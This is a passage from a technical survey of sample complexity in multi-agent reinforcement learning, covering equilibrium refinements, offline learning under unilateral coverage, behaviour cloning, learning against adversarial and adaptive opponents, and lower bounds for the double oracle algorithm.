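With more players, two opponents can deviate together and reach a part of the game that the certificate doesn't cover. Suppose ten players choose among five actions each, see one another's choices, and then play a second round. If nobody randomises in the first round of an equilibrium, the prescribed choices and all single deviations from them make 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 first-round outcomes. The equilibrium condition doesn't restrict play after the other 9,765,584, so a learner with a proven equilibrium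 may know nothing about how to play after two players deviate.

Play can also be poor inside the certificate. After a single deviation, the other players only have to respond in a way that makes the deviation unprofitable. For example, a firm might threaten a price war against any newcomer. If the newcomer stays out, the firm earns 2 and the newcomer 0. If the newcomer enters, each earns 1 by sharing the market or loses 1 in a price war. It is an exact Nash equilibrium for the newcomer to stay out and the firm to threaten war, but a newcomer who enters by mistake triggers a war that hurts the firm too. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives a similar example with grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then punishes forever. There, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium until one of them defects,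 but not afterwards.

In zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, but may fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In the example with left and right, the value is 0.6. If player 1 mistakenly goes right, player 2 could hold player 1 to 0.2, but player 2's equilibrium strategy may choose any reply that gives player 1 at most 0.6.

Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria*, compared their method for finding more robust equilibria with standard solvers, including counterfactual regret minimisation, on poker-like games. They averaged the players' regret over all information sets, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. Their method's average regret was lower by orders of magnitude.

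An approximate equilibrium allows even more of the game to go unexplored. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a situation arises with probability 0.01 whatever the players do, then a 0.01-equilibrium may include the worst possible play in that situation.

### Equilibria that hold everywhere

Game theorists therefore use stricter definitions of equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium from every point at which a self-contained game begins, so it rules out the price war. With hidden information, a player's best choice also depends on beliefs about which position they are in. Bayes' rule can't supply these beliefs at an information set that play never reaches, because it would have to divide by zero. Sequential equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium restrict what players may believe there and require every player's strategy to be a best reply given their beliefs.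 A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which each player must take every action with at least some tiny probability, as these minimum probabilities go to zero.

Under these definitions, certificates reduce exploration much less. In the open game with twenty moves, 2,047 leaves are enough to prove a Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium needs a good choice at each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 last decisions. A learner that has seen neither payoff at one of these decisions can only guess, so it needs at least one leaf for each, which is at least 256 times as many leaves as the Nash proof uses.

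If the learner can't jump to these positions, it also has to reach them through play. Suppose the best policy for reaching a certain state gets there with probability p per episode. That policy takes 1/p episodes on average, and no policy has more than an n·p chance of seeing the state within n episodes. When p is one in a million, a single visit takes a million episodes on average. Choosing among five actions to within 0.1 of the best takes about 500 visits, so about 500 million episodes.

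Several rare states can cost more than the rarest of them. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, consider a single learner that must collect c(x) samples of each combination x of step, state and action. If it succeeds with probability 1 − δ, the expected number of episodes is at least

(1 − δ) · min over ρ, max over x, of c(x)/ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the probability that a policy reaches x, and the minimum is over all policies. Suppose a thousand states lie behind a thousand doors, the learner can try one door per episode, and each opens with probability 0.01. A policy that divides its attempts equally reaches each state with probability 0.00001, so one visit to each takes on the order of 100,000 episodes, although any single state takes only 100. The bound holds even for a learner that knows all the transition probabilities, and Al-Marjani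 and colleagues give an algorithm that nearly matches it.

V-learning's bound on the number of episodes doesn't depend on p because it concerns only the gap from the start of the game. A state that play reaches with probability at most p can change a player's total payoff by at most p·H, which is 0.00001 when p is one in a million and the game has ten steps. The learner can ignore such a state. If the policy must be an equilibrium from every state, the learner can't ignore it, and no bound in terms of S, H, the action counts and ε is possible. For any number of episodes, there is a game with a state so rare that it is unlikely to appear in that many, which leaves the learner unable to tell which action is right there. Daskalakis and colleagues call such equilibria "impossible to learn" from episodes that begin at the start of the game, even if the policy may depend on the step.

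A generative model removes this obstacle, because the learner can sample a rare state as easily as a common one. The plug-in method samples every state equally often, so its result is close to an equilibrium from every state at every step. A game tree without hidden information is a Markov game in which every position is a state, so the same method learns a subgame-perfect equilibrium, using a number of samples proportional to the size of the whole tree.

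For game trees with hidden information, there appears to be no published bound on the number of samples needed to learn a subgame-perfect, sequential or trembling-hand equilibrium. Research on these equilibria mostly concerns computing them when the tree is known. Bernasconi and colleagues' method, for example, repeatedly visits the whole tree. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman adapt counterfactual regret minimisation to perfect Bayesian equilibria and prove that it works in two-player zero-sum games. They also run it on smaller trees estimated from simulator data. In their experiments, using perfect Bayesian equilibria to decide where to explore next gave better models of the game than using ordinary Nash equilibria.

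Trembles are an inefficient way to gather the data. If each player makes a given mistake one time in a hundred, a situation that takes three mistakes arises once in a million games. Getting close to a trembling-hand equilibrium can require far smaller trembles. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) proves that they may have to be doubly exponentially small, even in three-player potential games, and no feasible number of samples would contain a mistake that rare.

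Learning from other players' choices at rare information sets is harder still. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the learner offers payments for particular actions and infers what players want from how they respond. If play reaches an information set with probability at least ρ, each test there takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ρ². The players have low regret, but this still allows a total loss of about √N over N rounds. If they visit the information set only ρN times, they could therefore choose badly on every visit unless N is at least of order 1/ρ². When ρ is one in a thousand, a test takes on the order of a million rounds, although play reaches the information set about once every thousand rounds.

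## What a fixed dataset must contain

An offline learner can't replay a game with different actions to see what would have happened, so the situations and actions its data cover matter as well as the number of records.

For a single agent, a dataset that covers one optimal policy is enough. Suppose a learner wants the coin more likely to land heads, and its dataset holds 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and two flips of a fair coin, both heads. A learner who picks the highest average picks the fair coin. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a margin of error from each average. At 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of about 0.016 and 1.15, which lower the estimates to 0.58 for the better coin and −0.15 for the fair one. The pessimistic learner therefore picks the better coin despite having little data on the fair one.

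### Equilibrium play is not enough

This doesn't carry over to games. In the two zero-sum games below, player 1 chooses the row and receives the number in the cell, and player 2 chooses the column and pays it.

| | Game A, left | Game A, right | Game B, left | Game B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In game A, top is always better for player 1 and left is always better for player 2, so the equilibrium is top-left. In game B, the equilibrium is bottom-right. Suppose a dataset contains a million rounds of top-left and a million of bottom-right. It covers the equilibrium of whichever game it came from, but every recorded payoff is 0, so the dataset is equally consistent with both games. If player 1's learned strategy plays top with probability p, an opponent who plays left in game A wins 1 − p on average, and an opponent who plays right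 in game B wins p. The strategy is therefore exploitable by at least 1/2 in one of the games, no matter how many of these rounds the dataset contains.

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, prove the same point with a pair of games that have three actions per player. They measure the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, called the duality gap, and show that any output has a duality gap of at least 1 in one of their games. (The games above give the same figure. If player 2 plays left with probability q, the gaps are 2 − p − q and p + q, which add up to 2.)

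Unlike a coin's value, a row's value depends on the opponent, because it is the row's payoff against the opponent's best reply. The learner therefore needs data on the opponent's replies to judge a row.

### Unilateral coverage

The condition that replaces coverage of the optimal policy is unilateral coverage. The data must cover an equilibrium (μ\*, ν\*) and everything that can happen when one player deviates from it while the other does not. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, measure how well a dataset does this. Let d_h^{μ,ν}(s, a, b) be the probability that state s and actions a and b occur at step h when the players follow μ and ν, and let ρ_h(s, a, b) be the probability of the same combination in the play that produced the data. The coefficient is

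C\* = min over equilibria (μ\*, ν\*), max over h, s, a, b, μ, ν of max{ d_h^{μ\*,ν}(s, a, b) / ρ_h(s, a, b), d_h^{μ,ν\*}(s, a, b) / ρ_h(s, a, b) }

It is finite only if the data cover every single-player deviation from some equilibrium.

In a one-step game whose equilibrium is a single cell, the condition requires data on a cross made up of the equilibrium's row and column. The row is needed to check that player 2 can't do better by switching actions, and the column to check the same for player 1. With 1,000 actions each, the cross has 1,999 of the million cells. C\* is 1,999 if the data are spread evenly over the cross, and a million if they are spread evenly over the whole table. If 99 per cent of the data are equilibrium play and the other 1 per cent are spread evenly over the rest of the cross, C\* ≈ 200,000, a hundred times worse than with an even spread over the cross. When an equilibrium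 mixes all the actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, the condition requires data on the whole table.

The cross is the offline counterpart of a certificate, which must also cover what a single player can reach by deviating. An online learner can explore to find the missing parts of a certificate, but an offline learner needs them to be in the dataset already.

Leaving out a single cell of the cross can make it impossible to learn an equilibrium. Cui and Du's example uses two games that differ only in the bottom-left cell. In both, the payoff is 0.25 at top-left, 0.5 at top-right and 0.75 at bottom-right. The bottom-left payoff is 0 in one game, which makes top-left the equilibrium, and 1 in the other, which makes bottom-right the equilibrium. With unlimited data on the three shared cells and none on bottom-left, any output has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games. Therefore,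 no weaker coverage condition can guarantee success in every game.

Zhong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for games in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They define the relative uncertainty of a dataset, which in a small table reduces to 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of records of the least-recorded cell in the cross. Their algorithm's gap is at most the relative uncertainty times a factor that depends on the number of features, the length of the game and logarithms. For any algorithm, there is a game and a dataset on which the average gap is at least a constant times the relative uncertainty. Records outside the cross don't affect the measure, so a learner can find a much better strategy than random play from data produced by random play.

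Features can let us infer payoffs that are missing from the dataset. Suppose we know that each payoff in Cui and Du's example is the sum of a number for the row and a number for the column. Then the bottom-left payoff must be 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the three recorded cells determine the game.

### Pessimism for both players

Unilateral coverage is also sufficient. Cui and Du's algorithm builds two copies of the game from the data, one for each player, and solves each backwards from the last step. In player 1's copy, it lowers every estimated payoff by a margin of error and gives combinations that never occur in the data the lowest possible value. In player 2's copy, it raises the estimates in the same way. Each player then uses their equilibrium strategy from their own copy.

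Player 1's strategy guarantees at least as much in the real game as in the low copy. Because it is the best strategy in the low copy, it guarantees at least as much there as μ\* does. The guarantee of μ\* is lower in the low copy than in the real game only because of the margins on combinations that arise when player 1 follows μ\*, and unilateral coverage keeps those margins small.

A refined version of the algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms, from about

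C\* · S · A · B · H³ / ε² recorded episodes,

where A and B are the players' action counts and ε is at most about 1/√H. For the ball game with five squares, ten steps and three actions each, C\* = 20 and ε = 0.1 would give 90 million episodes. If the players move in turns, the factor A·B disappears and the figure is 10 million. That matches a lower bound of C\*·S·H³/ε², which comes from the single-agent problem. When players move simultaneously, the equilibrium may be mixed, and the proof loses the factor A·B in adding up the errors over many cells.

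Later that year, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) reduced this factor to A + B by putting one margin of error on the value of a whole strategy instead of one on each cell. The value of a mixed strategy is an average over joint actions, and errors mostly cancel in an average. For example, if we flip each of 100 coins 100 times, each coin's share of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.05, but the average share has a standard deviation of only 0.005. Subtracting a margin from every coin before averaging makes the final margin ten times too wide, and a learner needs 100 times the data to make up for it.

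The same idea works with many players. For each product policy, the learner estimates an upper bound on what the players could gain by deviating, then chooses the policy with the lowest bound. The number of samples grows with ΣAᵢ (the sum of the players' action counts) times a version of C\* that covers deviations by any one player.

Learning a Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many payoff queries, but a fixed dataset can avoid this requirement because, according to Cui and Du, the coverage assumption supplies information about the equilibrium. Consider a one-step game with ten players and five actions each. If, in every recorded round, nine players follow the equilibrium while the tenth, chosen at random, tries a random action, the coverage coefficient is at most 10 × 5 = 50. If all ten players choose at random and the equilibrium is a single combination of actions, the coefficient is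 5^10 = 9,765,625. Collecting the data without knowing the equilibrium still takes exponentially many queries.

### Games that need less and methods that need more

Some games need less data than the worst case. Suppose ten players all receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the dataset shows that one joint action gives a reward of 1. No player can gain by deviating, so the data on that joint action alone prove that it is a Nash equilibrium.

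*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) gives an error bound that partly accounts for such differences between games. The bound trades off how well the data cover a deviation against how close that deviation comes to a best response, so the data need not cover all deviations equally well. It is never worse than the bound from unilateral coverage, and on some games it is much better. It applies to Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

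Other methods need more data than the cross. A natural approach is to fit a model of the game to the records and run an ordinary equilibrium solver on the model. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to predict the next state and the rewards, then runs solvers such as counterfactual regret minimisation on the network instead of the real game. But if the solver relies on the model everywhere, a single bad prediction can lead to a wrong result.

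Suppose every payoff in a two-by-two game is 0 except in the bottom-right cell, where player 1 loses 1. Top-left is an equilibrium, and its cross contains every cell except bottom-right. If bottom-right is missing from the data and the model predicts 0 there, bottom looks as good as top, and a solver that returns bottom leaves player 1 exploitable by 1. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about the missing cell and chooses top. Without pessimism, a guarantee for every game requires uniform coverage, meaning data on every combination of state, step and joint action.

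Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that unilateral coverage is still enough, and equilibrium coverage is still not, when the records contain only each player's preference between two recorded episodes instead of payoffs. In their experiments in simulated particle worlds and the cooking game Overcooked, adding trivial play to expert demonstrations significantly improved the results.

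Tampering is more damaging when coverage is weaker. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let an attacker alter a fraction κ of the preference data. Their algorithms limit the Nash gap to roughly the order of κ under uniform coverage and √κ under unilateral coverage. With 1 per cent of the data altered, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.1, before multiplying by factors that depend on the number of players, the length of the game and the quality of the coverage.

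### Checking the condition

Unilateral coverage is defined in terms of an equilibrium that the learner doesn't know. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call this circular, since one must already know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are sufficient to find it.

The objection is weaker for someone who already has a dataset. Cui and Du's algorithm doesn't take C\* as an input, and with high probability its duality gap is at most the value of the high copy of the game minus the value of the low copy. In the example with games A and B, the low copy puts −1 in both unrecorded cells and has the value −1/2, while the high copy has the value 1/2. The learner can therefore tell that its gap may be as large as 1, and no learner could have guaranteed a smaller gap. The circularity is still a problem for someone who has to decide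 what to record, or who wants to know in advance whether a dataset is worth buying.

Chen and Zhang propose to measure coverage from a known reference policy instead of the equilibrium. The dataset must cover what happens when one player deviates and the others follow the reference, and the learner can estimate this from the data. Each player then maximises their payoff minus a penalty for departing from the reference,

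(1/η) · KL(πᵢ, πᵢ^ref),

where η sets how weak the penalty is. At an equilibrium of this penalised game, a player's probability for any action is at most e^η times the reference probability, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. So data that cover deviations from the reference also cover deviations from the penalised equilibrium, up to a factor of about e^(ηm) for m players. Up to logarithms, the gap in the penalised game is at most about

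m · η · C_uni · e^(ηm) / n

after n samples, where C_uni is the coverage coefficient for the reference. It falls as 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n, because the first-order estimation errors cancel.

The penalty changes the game. With a uniform reference and A actions, a player at the penalised equilibrium could still gain up to (ln A)/η by deviating in the original game. To guarantee a gain of at most 0.05 with five actions, η must be about 32, which makes e^(ηm) about 10²⁸ even for two players. Allowing a gain of 0.5 lowers the factor to about 600 for two players, but it is still about 10¹⁴ for ten. If the reference is already an equilibrium, the penalty does not move it, but then there is little left to learn. The theorem also covers only one-step games, in which the players see a context and act once.

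### Copying experts

If the recorded players are known to be playing an equilibrium, a learner can copy them and needs no payoff data. Every record from game A would then show top-left, which is the equilibrium. The earlier dataset was useless because it contained two candidate cells and no way to tell which was the equilibrium.

The method, called behaviour cloning, can fail in longer games. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with three states. In the first, player 2 chooses whether to move to a quiet state, where neither player earns anything, or to a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. At equilibrium, player 2 chooses the quiet state, so the experts never play matching pennies and the records don't show how player 1 should play it. Player 2 would lose by entering that state against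 the experts, but can gain by entering it against a learner who had to guess how to play there.

Freihaut and colleagues measure this with a coefficient that compares how often a state can arise with how often it appears in the data. Write μᴱ and νᴱ for the experts' strategies and ρ_h(s) for the probability of state s at step h in the data. Then

C_max = max over μ, ν, h, s of max{ d_h^{μᴱ,ν′}(s) / ρ_h(s), d_h^{μ′,νᴱ}(s) / ρ_h(s) },

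where ν′ is any best response to μ, and μ′ any best response to ν. The maximum over μ includes bad strategies, so the data must cover the states that an opponent would steer towards to exploit somebody's mistakes. This is milder than unilateral coverage, because the data need only contain the states and not the deviating actions. The experts' own choices show what to do there.

Copying provably takes at least on the order of C_max/ε² samples. The proof uses two versions of the matching-pennies game whose values differ by ε, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² visits to the matching-pennies state. If recorded play enters that state once in 1,000 episodes, C_max is about 1,000. For ε = 0.1, the proof then requires about 100 visits to that state, which take about 100,000 episodes.

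If the records never contain the state, C_max is infinite, and for every method that learns only from the records there is a game where its expected gap is at least (H − 1)/60, where H is the number of steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1. For ten steps this bound is only 0.15, but more records of the same kind don't reduce it. The result holds even when the records cover every state that an opponent could profitably reach against the experts.

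A learner that can play the game and question an expert avoids this problem, because it can steer towards states that the records lack and ask what the expert would do there. Freihaut and colleagues' algorithm first learns how to reach each state at each step while one player follows the expert's strategy, and then questions the expert in those states. It needs about H⁷·S³·A³/ε² answers, where A is the larger action count, and this number does not depend on C_max. The best earlier method needed a number of answers that grew as 1/ε⁸.

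Behaviour cloning has a sample-complexity upper bound of H⁴·S·A·C_max²/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, querying the expert has the better guarantee when C_max exceeds H^1.5·S·A, which is about 190 for a game with three states, two actions and ten steps.

### Rewards that come later

People often collect data before choosing the players' rewards. For example, a company might record how vehicles move through a junction and decide only afterwards how to weigh speed against comfort. Unilateral coverage is then hard to plan for, because changing the rewards can change the equilibrium, and with it the action profiles the data must cover.

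Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, work out the cost of this in two-player zero-sum games with a simulator. With discount factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the episode length. A learner who chooses its samples without using the rewards needs about

S·A·B / ((1 − γ)³·ε²) samples,

and the plug-in method achieves this. When the rewards are available during sampling, the lower bound has A + B in place of A·B. With 1,000 actions each, the two expressions differ by a factor of 500. For a single agent there is no such difference.

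To see where the product comes from, suppose each joint action leads to a good or a bad state with unknown probabilities. After the sampling, someone sets the rewards so that player 2 always prefers one particular column, and player 1 must choose between one particular row and a safe row of known value. Player 1's right choice then depends on a single cell. Since that cell could be any of the A·B cells, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² samples of each one, although it will use the samples from only a few cells.

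Q-FTRL, the simulator algorithm whose sample complexity grows with the sum of the action counts, avoids this by drawing the opponents' actions from their current strategies, so it mostly samples the actions those strategies favor. Because the strategies depend on the rewards, Q-FTRL has to sample again if the rewards change, while the plug-in method can reuse its data and only has to solve the new game.

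## The cost of preparing for new opponents

An equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game is safe, but it can earn far less than a weak opponent would allow. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first half of K games and paper for the second half. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, while a player who always chose paper would have won K/2 games. In other games an equilibrium strategy isn't safe, because it depends on the other players following their parts of the equilibrium. A learner that will meet unfamiliar opponents therefore has to learn about them as well as the game.

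### Opponents who change from game to game

In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) measure a learner's regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, which may react to what the opponent does during an episode. Their hardest example is a game with one state, two actions per player and H steps. The only reward comes at the last step, where the learner receives 1 if its action matches the opponent's and 0 otherwise. Before each episode, the opponent draws one of the 2^H possible action sequences at random and then plays it.

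The learner wins half the episodes on average whatever it does, because the opponent's last action is a fresh coin toss. With H = 20, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible openings of 19 actions, so few repeat in 1,000 episodes, and the opponent's opening nearly always identifies the episode. A policy chosen in hindsight, which looks up each opening in a list and plays the action that followed it, would have won about 999.5 of the 1,000 episodes on average.

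Liu and colleagues prove that regret over K episodes is of order min(K, 2^H), even if the opponent reveals its whole sequence after each episode. Seeing the sequence doesn't help because the next one is unrelated to it. With H = 20, the average regret falls to 0.05 only after about 33 million episodes, when each opening has occurred about 64 times.

Better preparation would not have helped here, since nobody could have written the list before the episodes took place. If the opponent draws its opening at random but takes its last action from a secret list that never changes, the loss is real, because a player who knew the list would win every episode. A learner has to see an opening once to know what follows it, and seeing 99 per cent of the openings takes about 2.4 million episodes.

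Regret is manageable if either the comparison policies or the opponent's policies are limited, provided that the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. Suppose the learner competes only with Markov policies. After each episode it can estimate how every one of them would have done against the revealed policy, and shift weight towards those with the best records. The opponent may use any policies it likes. The regret is at most about

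√(H⁴ · S² · A · K),

where A counts pairs of actions, one for each player. In the ball game, which has nine pairs, the average regret falls to 1 after about 2.25 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The list of openings is not a Markov policy, so this result doesn't conflict with the exponential bound.

If instead the opponent uses only L different policies, the learner can compete with every policy, including those that react to the past. The best policy in hindsight is always a best reply to some mixture of the opponent's L policies, and the learner needs to consider only such replies. Its regret is at most about

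√( K · H² · (S²·A·H² + L·S·A·H + L²) ).

In the ball game, this means 7.75 million episodes to reach an average regret of 1 against 100 policies, and 10.5 billion against 10,000. The learner doesn't need to know the policies in advance, and new ones can keep appearing as long as their number grows more slowly than √K.

A learner that sees only the opponent's actions has a much harder problem. For example, an opponent could use one fixed policy that lets the learner win only after a secret sequence of 20 moves, so the learner must search among about a million sequences. If the opponent revealed its policy, one episode would be enough. Liu and colleagues show that a reactive opponent can reproduce any environment with hidden states, so learning to play against it is as hard as learning in the worst such environment. They also prove an exponential bound for an opponent that picks one of H Markov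 policies at random before each episode.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Liu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep regret well below K in every game, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent picks from about H known policies and reveals its choice. Their algorithm for Markov comparison policies keeps a weight for each policy, which means 3^50 weights in the ball game.

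A learner can be judged against a weaker benchmark, the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated zero-sum normal-form games in which the learner sees only its own noisy payoffs. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret of order √T over T rounds is unavoidable, even in simple games. But if the game has a strict equilibrium in which no player randomises, the learner's shortfall from its equilibrium payoff grows only like log T. Whenever the opponent departs from equilibrium, the learner's equilibrium action earns more than the benchmark, and this surplus offsets losses from the learner's own mistakes.

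The logarithmic bound includes a factor that depends on the game, and Ito and colleagues prove that some such factor is necessary. With ten actions and a payoff difference of 0.1 whenever one player leaves the equilibrium, the factor is about 900. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic bound then becomes smaller than the √T bound only after about 24 million rounds.

### Opponents who react to the learner

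Ordinary regret compares the learner's reward with what another policy would have earned against the policies the opponents actually played. But opponents who react to the learner would have played differently against another policy. For example, a firm that starts a price war can have zero regret against its rivals' low prices, even though keeping its own price high would have avoided the war.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, use policy regret to take this into account. Let fₜ be the opponent's rule for choosing a policy in episode t, given all of the learner's policies up to and including that episode. Policy regret over T episodes is

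max over π of Σₜ [ V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πᵗ, fₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ)) ].

The comparison policy π therefore faces the opponent that would have developed if the learner had played π from the start.

Against an opponent with unlimited memory, no learner can avoid policy regret that grows in proportion to T. The learner must choose its first policy without knowing anything about the opponent. Let π¹ be the policy it is most likely to choose. Nguyen-Tang and Arora construct an opponent that plays one way forever if the learner starts with π¹ and another way forever if it doesn't. The learner earns less in the first case, so a learner that starts with π¹ loses a constant amount in every later episode. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because it can't do any better against the opponent it faces.

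If the learner spreads its first choice over N policies, it may choose π¹ with probability only 1/N. But the opponent can instead reward only the policy the learner is least likely to choose, so the learner's first choice is wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/N.

Limiting the opponent's memory removes this trap but isn't enough. An opponent that ignores the learner can still switch between policies in a pattern that takes a number of episodes exponential in H to learn, for the same reason as in the example with H Markov policies. So Nguyen-Tang and Arora also require the opponent to be stationary, meaning it applies the same rule in every episode. If the opponent's policy depends only on the learner's current policy, the learner can treat each of its own policies as an arm of a bandit, but there are A^(HS) deterministic Markov policies, where A is now the learner's number of actions. In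 the ball game that is again 3^50.

No learner can always avoid this search. An opponent could choose a losing last move against one of the learner's policies and a winning one against all the others. A policy that differs from the right one at a single square and step then earns nothing and gives no hint that the learner was close. The policy regret is of order min(T, A^(HS)). Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode doesn't help, because the learner needs to know how the opponent would have responded to policies it didn't play.

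The condition that restores learning is consistency. An opponent is consistent if, whenever two of the learner's policies agree at a state and step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the ball game the learner then has only 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 responses to learn, one for each combination of step, square and its own action. For an opponent that is stationary, consistent and responds only to the current policy, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give an algorithm with policy regret of about

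√(H⁵ · S · A² · B · T)

for large T, where B is the opponent's number of actions. An average of 1 per episode in the ball game takes about 13.5 million episodes.

If the opponent remembers the learner's last m policies, the learner loses up to m − 1 episodes after each change of policy, before the opponent has forgotten the old one, so it must change policy rarely. The bound on the number of episodes also grows as the rarest reachable situation becomes rarer. It is a million times larger if that situation arises once in a million episodes than if it arises in every episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora think that some such dependence is necessary but haven't proved it.

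The claim that consistency is natural for opponents who pursue their own interests seems too generous. An opponent that plays a best reply to the learner's current policy is often not consistent, because its best move now depends on what the learner will do later. Suppose the opponent can steer play to one of two states, and the learner changes its policy in only one of them. The opponent may now want to steer to the other state, even though the learner's policy at the point where the opponent chooses hasn't changed. Consistency also rules out opponents who punish, for a similar reason. The positive result covers opponents who respond to each situation separately, and these may be uncommon in games that last more than one step.

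### Training against a growing set of strategies

Another way to prepare is to collect opponents during training. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, does this for two-player games. Each player starts with a single policy. In every round, the algorithm

1. finds the payoffs of all pairs of policies collected so far,
2. computes a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which players choose only among these policies,
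3. finds each player's best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and
4. adds the best responses to the collection.

The algorithm stops when neither player's best response gains more than ε. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the first round adds paper and the second adds scissors. In the third round, the equilibrium is to play each move with equal probability, so neither player can gain and the algorithm stops.

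Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) is a deep-learning version of the double oracle algorithm. In each round, it trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response, and estimates payoffs by having the policies play one another. It often finds strong strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds, but in the worst case the number of rounds is exponential in the size of the game.

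Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a game they call the bigger-number game. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one, and neither player scores if the numbers are equal. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

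Suppose both players' collections contain only 3. The best response is 4, which wins 2, while any higher number wins only 1. In the next round both players pick 4, and the best response is 5. In general, if M is the highest number either player has collected, no best response is higher than M + 1, so the highest number rises by at most one each round. If the players start with random numbers, the higher of the two is on average about 2n/3, so the algorithm needs at least about n/3 more rounds.

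The strategies don't get gradually closer to equilibrium along the way. Until one of the players has collected n − 1, either could win at least 1 by picking M + 1. Because the game is zero-sum, at least one of them has an expected payoff of 0 or less and would gain at least 1 by switching. Stopping before then therefore leaves a gap of at least 1.

This game can have few states even when n is huge. With n = 2^k, the players can write their numbers in binary and enter them one digit at a time from left to right, without seeing each other's digits. The state only has to record whether the numbers are equal so far and, if not, whether they could still differ by exactly one. They can only if every digit after the first difference is 0 in the larger number and 1 in the smaller, as with 1000 and 0111 (8 and 7). This takes a few states per digit, so the number of states is proportional to k. With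 k = 20, the game has at most about a hundred states, but the algorithm needs about 350,000 rounds on average.

Double oracle can avoid this simply by having both players begin with random digits. The best response is then to enter 1 every time, because this produces the highest number, which beats nearly everything and wins an average of 1 point. Double oracle therefore has the equilibrium strategy after one round. The slow case depends on each player starting with one arbitrary fixed policy, so the collection lacks the variety needed to learn that higher numbers are better.

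In some games several best responses are equally good, or the small game has several equilibria. Some of Zhang and Sandholm's results, identified in the table, assume adversarial tie-breaking, where the algorithm always makes the choice that slows it down most. In every case the number of rounds is exponential in k, while the number of states is polynomial in k.

| Game | What the players see | Starting policies | Ties between equilibria | Ties between best responses | Accuracy at which it is slow |
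|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the other player's string of k digits (zero-sum) | everything | any | any | any | only ε below about 2^(−k) |
| Bigger-number game (zero-sum) | not the other's digits | random | none arise | none arise | constant ε |
| Bigger-number game without the bonus for being one higher (zero-sum) | everything | random | none arise | adversarial | constant ε |
| Game tree, not zero-sum | part of the game | adversarial | adversarial | any | ε below about 1/k |
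| Game tree, zero-sum | everything | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial | ε below about 2/k |

In the version without the bonus, the lower bound depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Every number higher than the opponent's is a best response, and the bound assumes that the algorithm always picks the lowest. An algorithm that picked one at random would usually jump far ahead and finish within a few dozen rounds. It is an open question whether double oracle can be exponentially slow on game trees without adversarial choices.

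Unlike the other lower bounds for learning equilibria, these results concern one algorithm and count rounds instead of samples. A small number of rounds doesn't guarantee a small number of samples, because Zhang and Sandholm assume exact payoffs and exact best responses, and a learner has to estimate both. After 100 rounds each player has about 101 policies, which makes about 10,200 pairs. Estimating each pair's payoff to within about 0.05 takes around 400 episodes, or about 4 million in all. Each best response is also a reinforcement learning problem, and finding one can take exponentially many episodes if the opponent reacts only to a secret sequence.

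### Mixing at every decision

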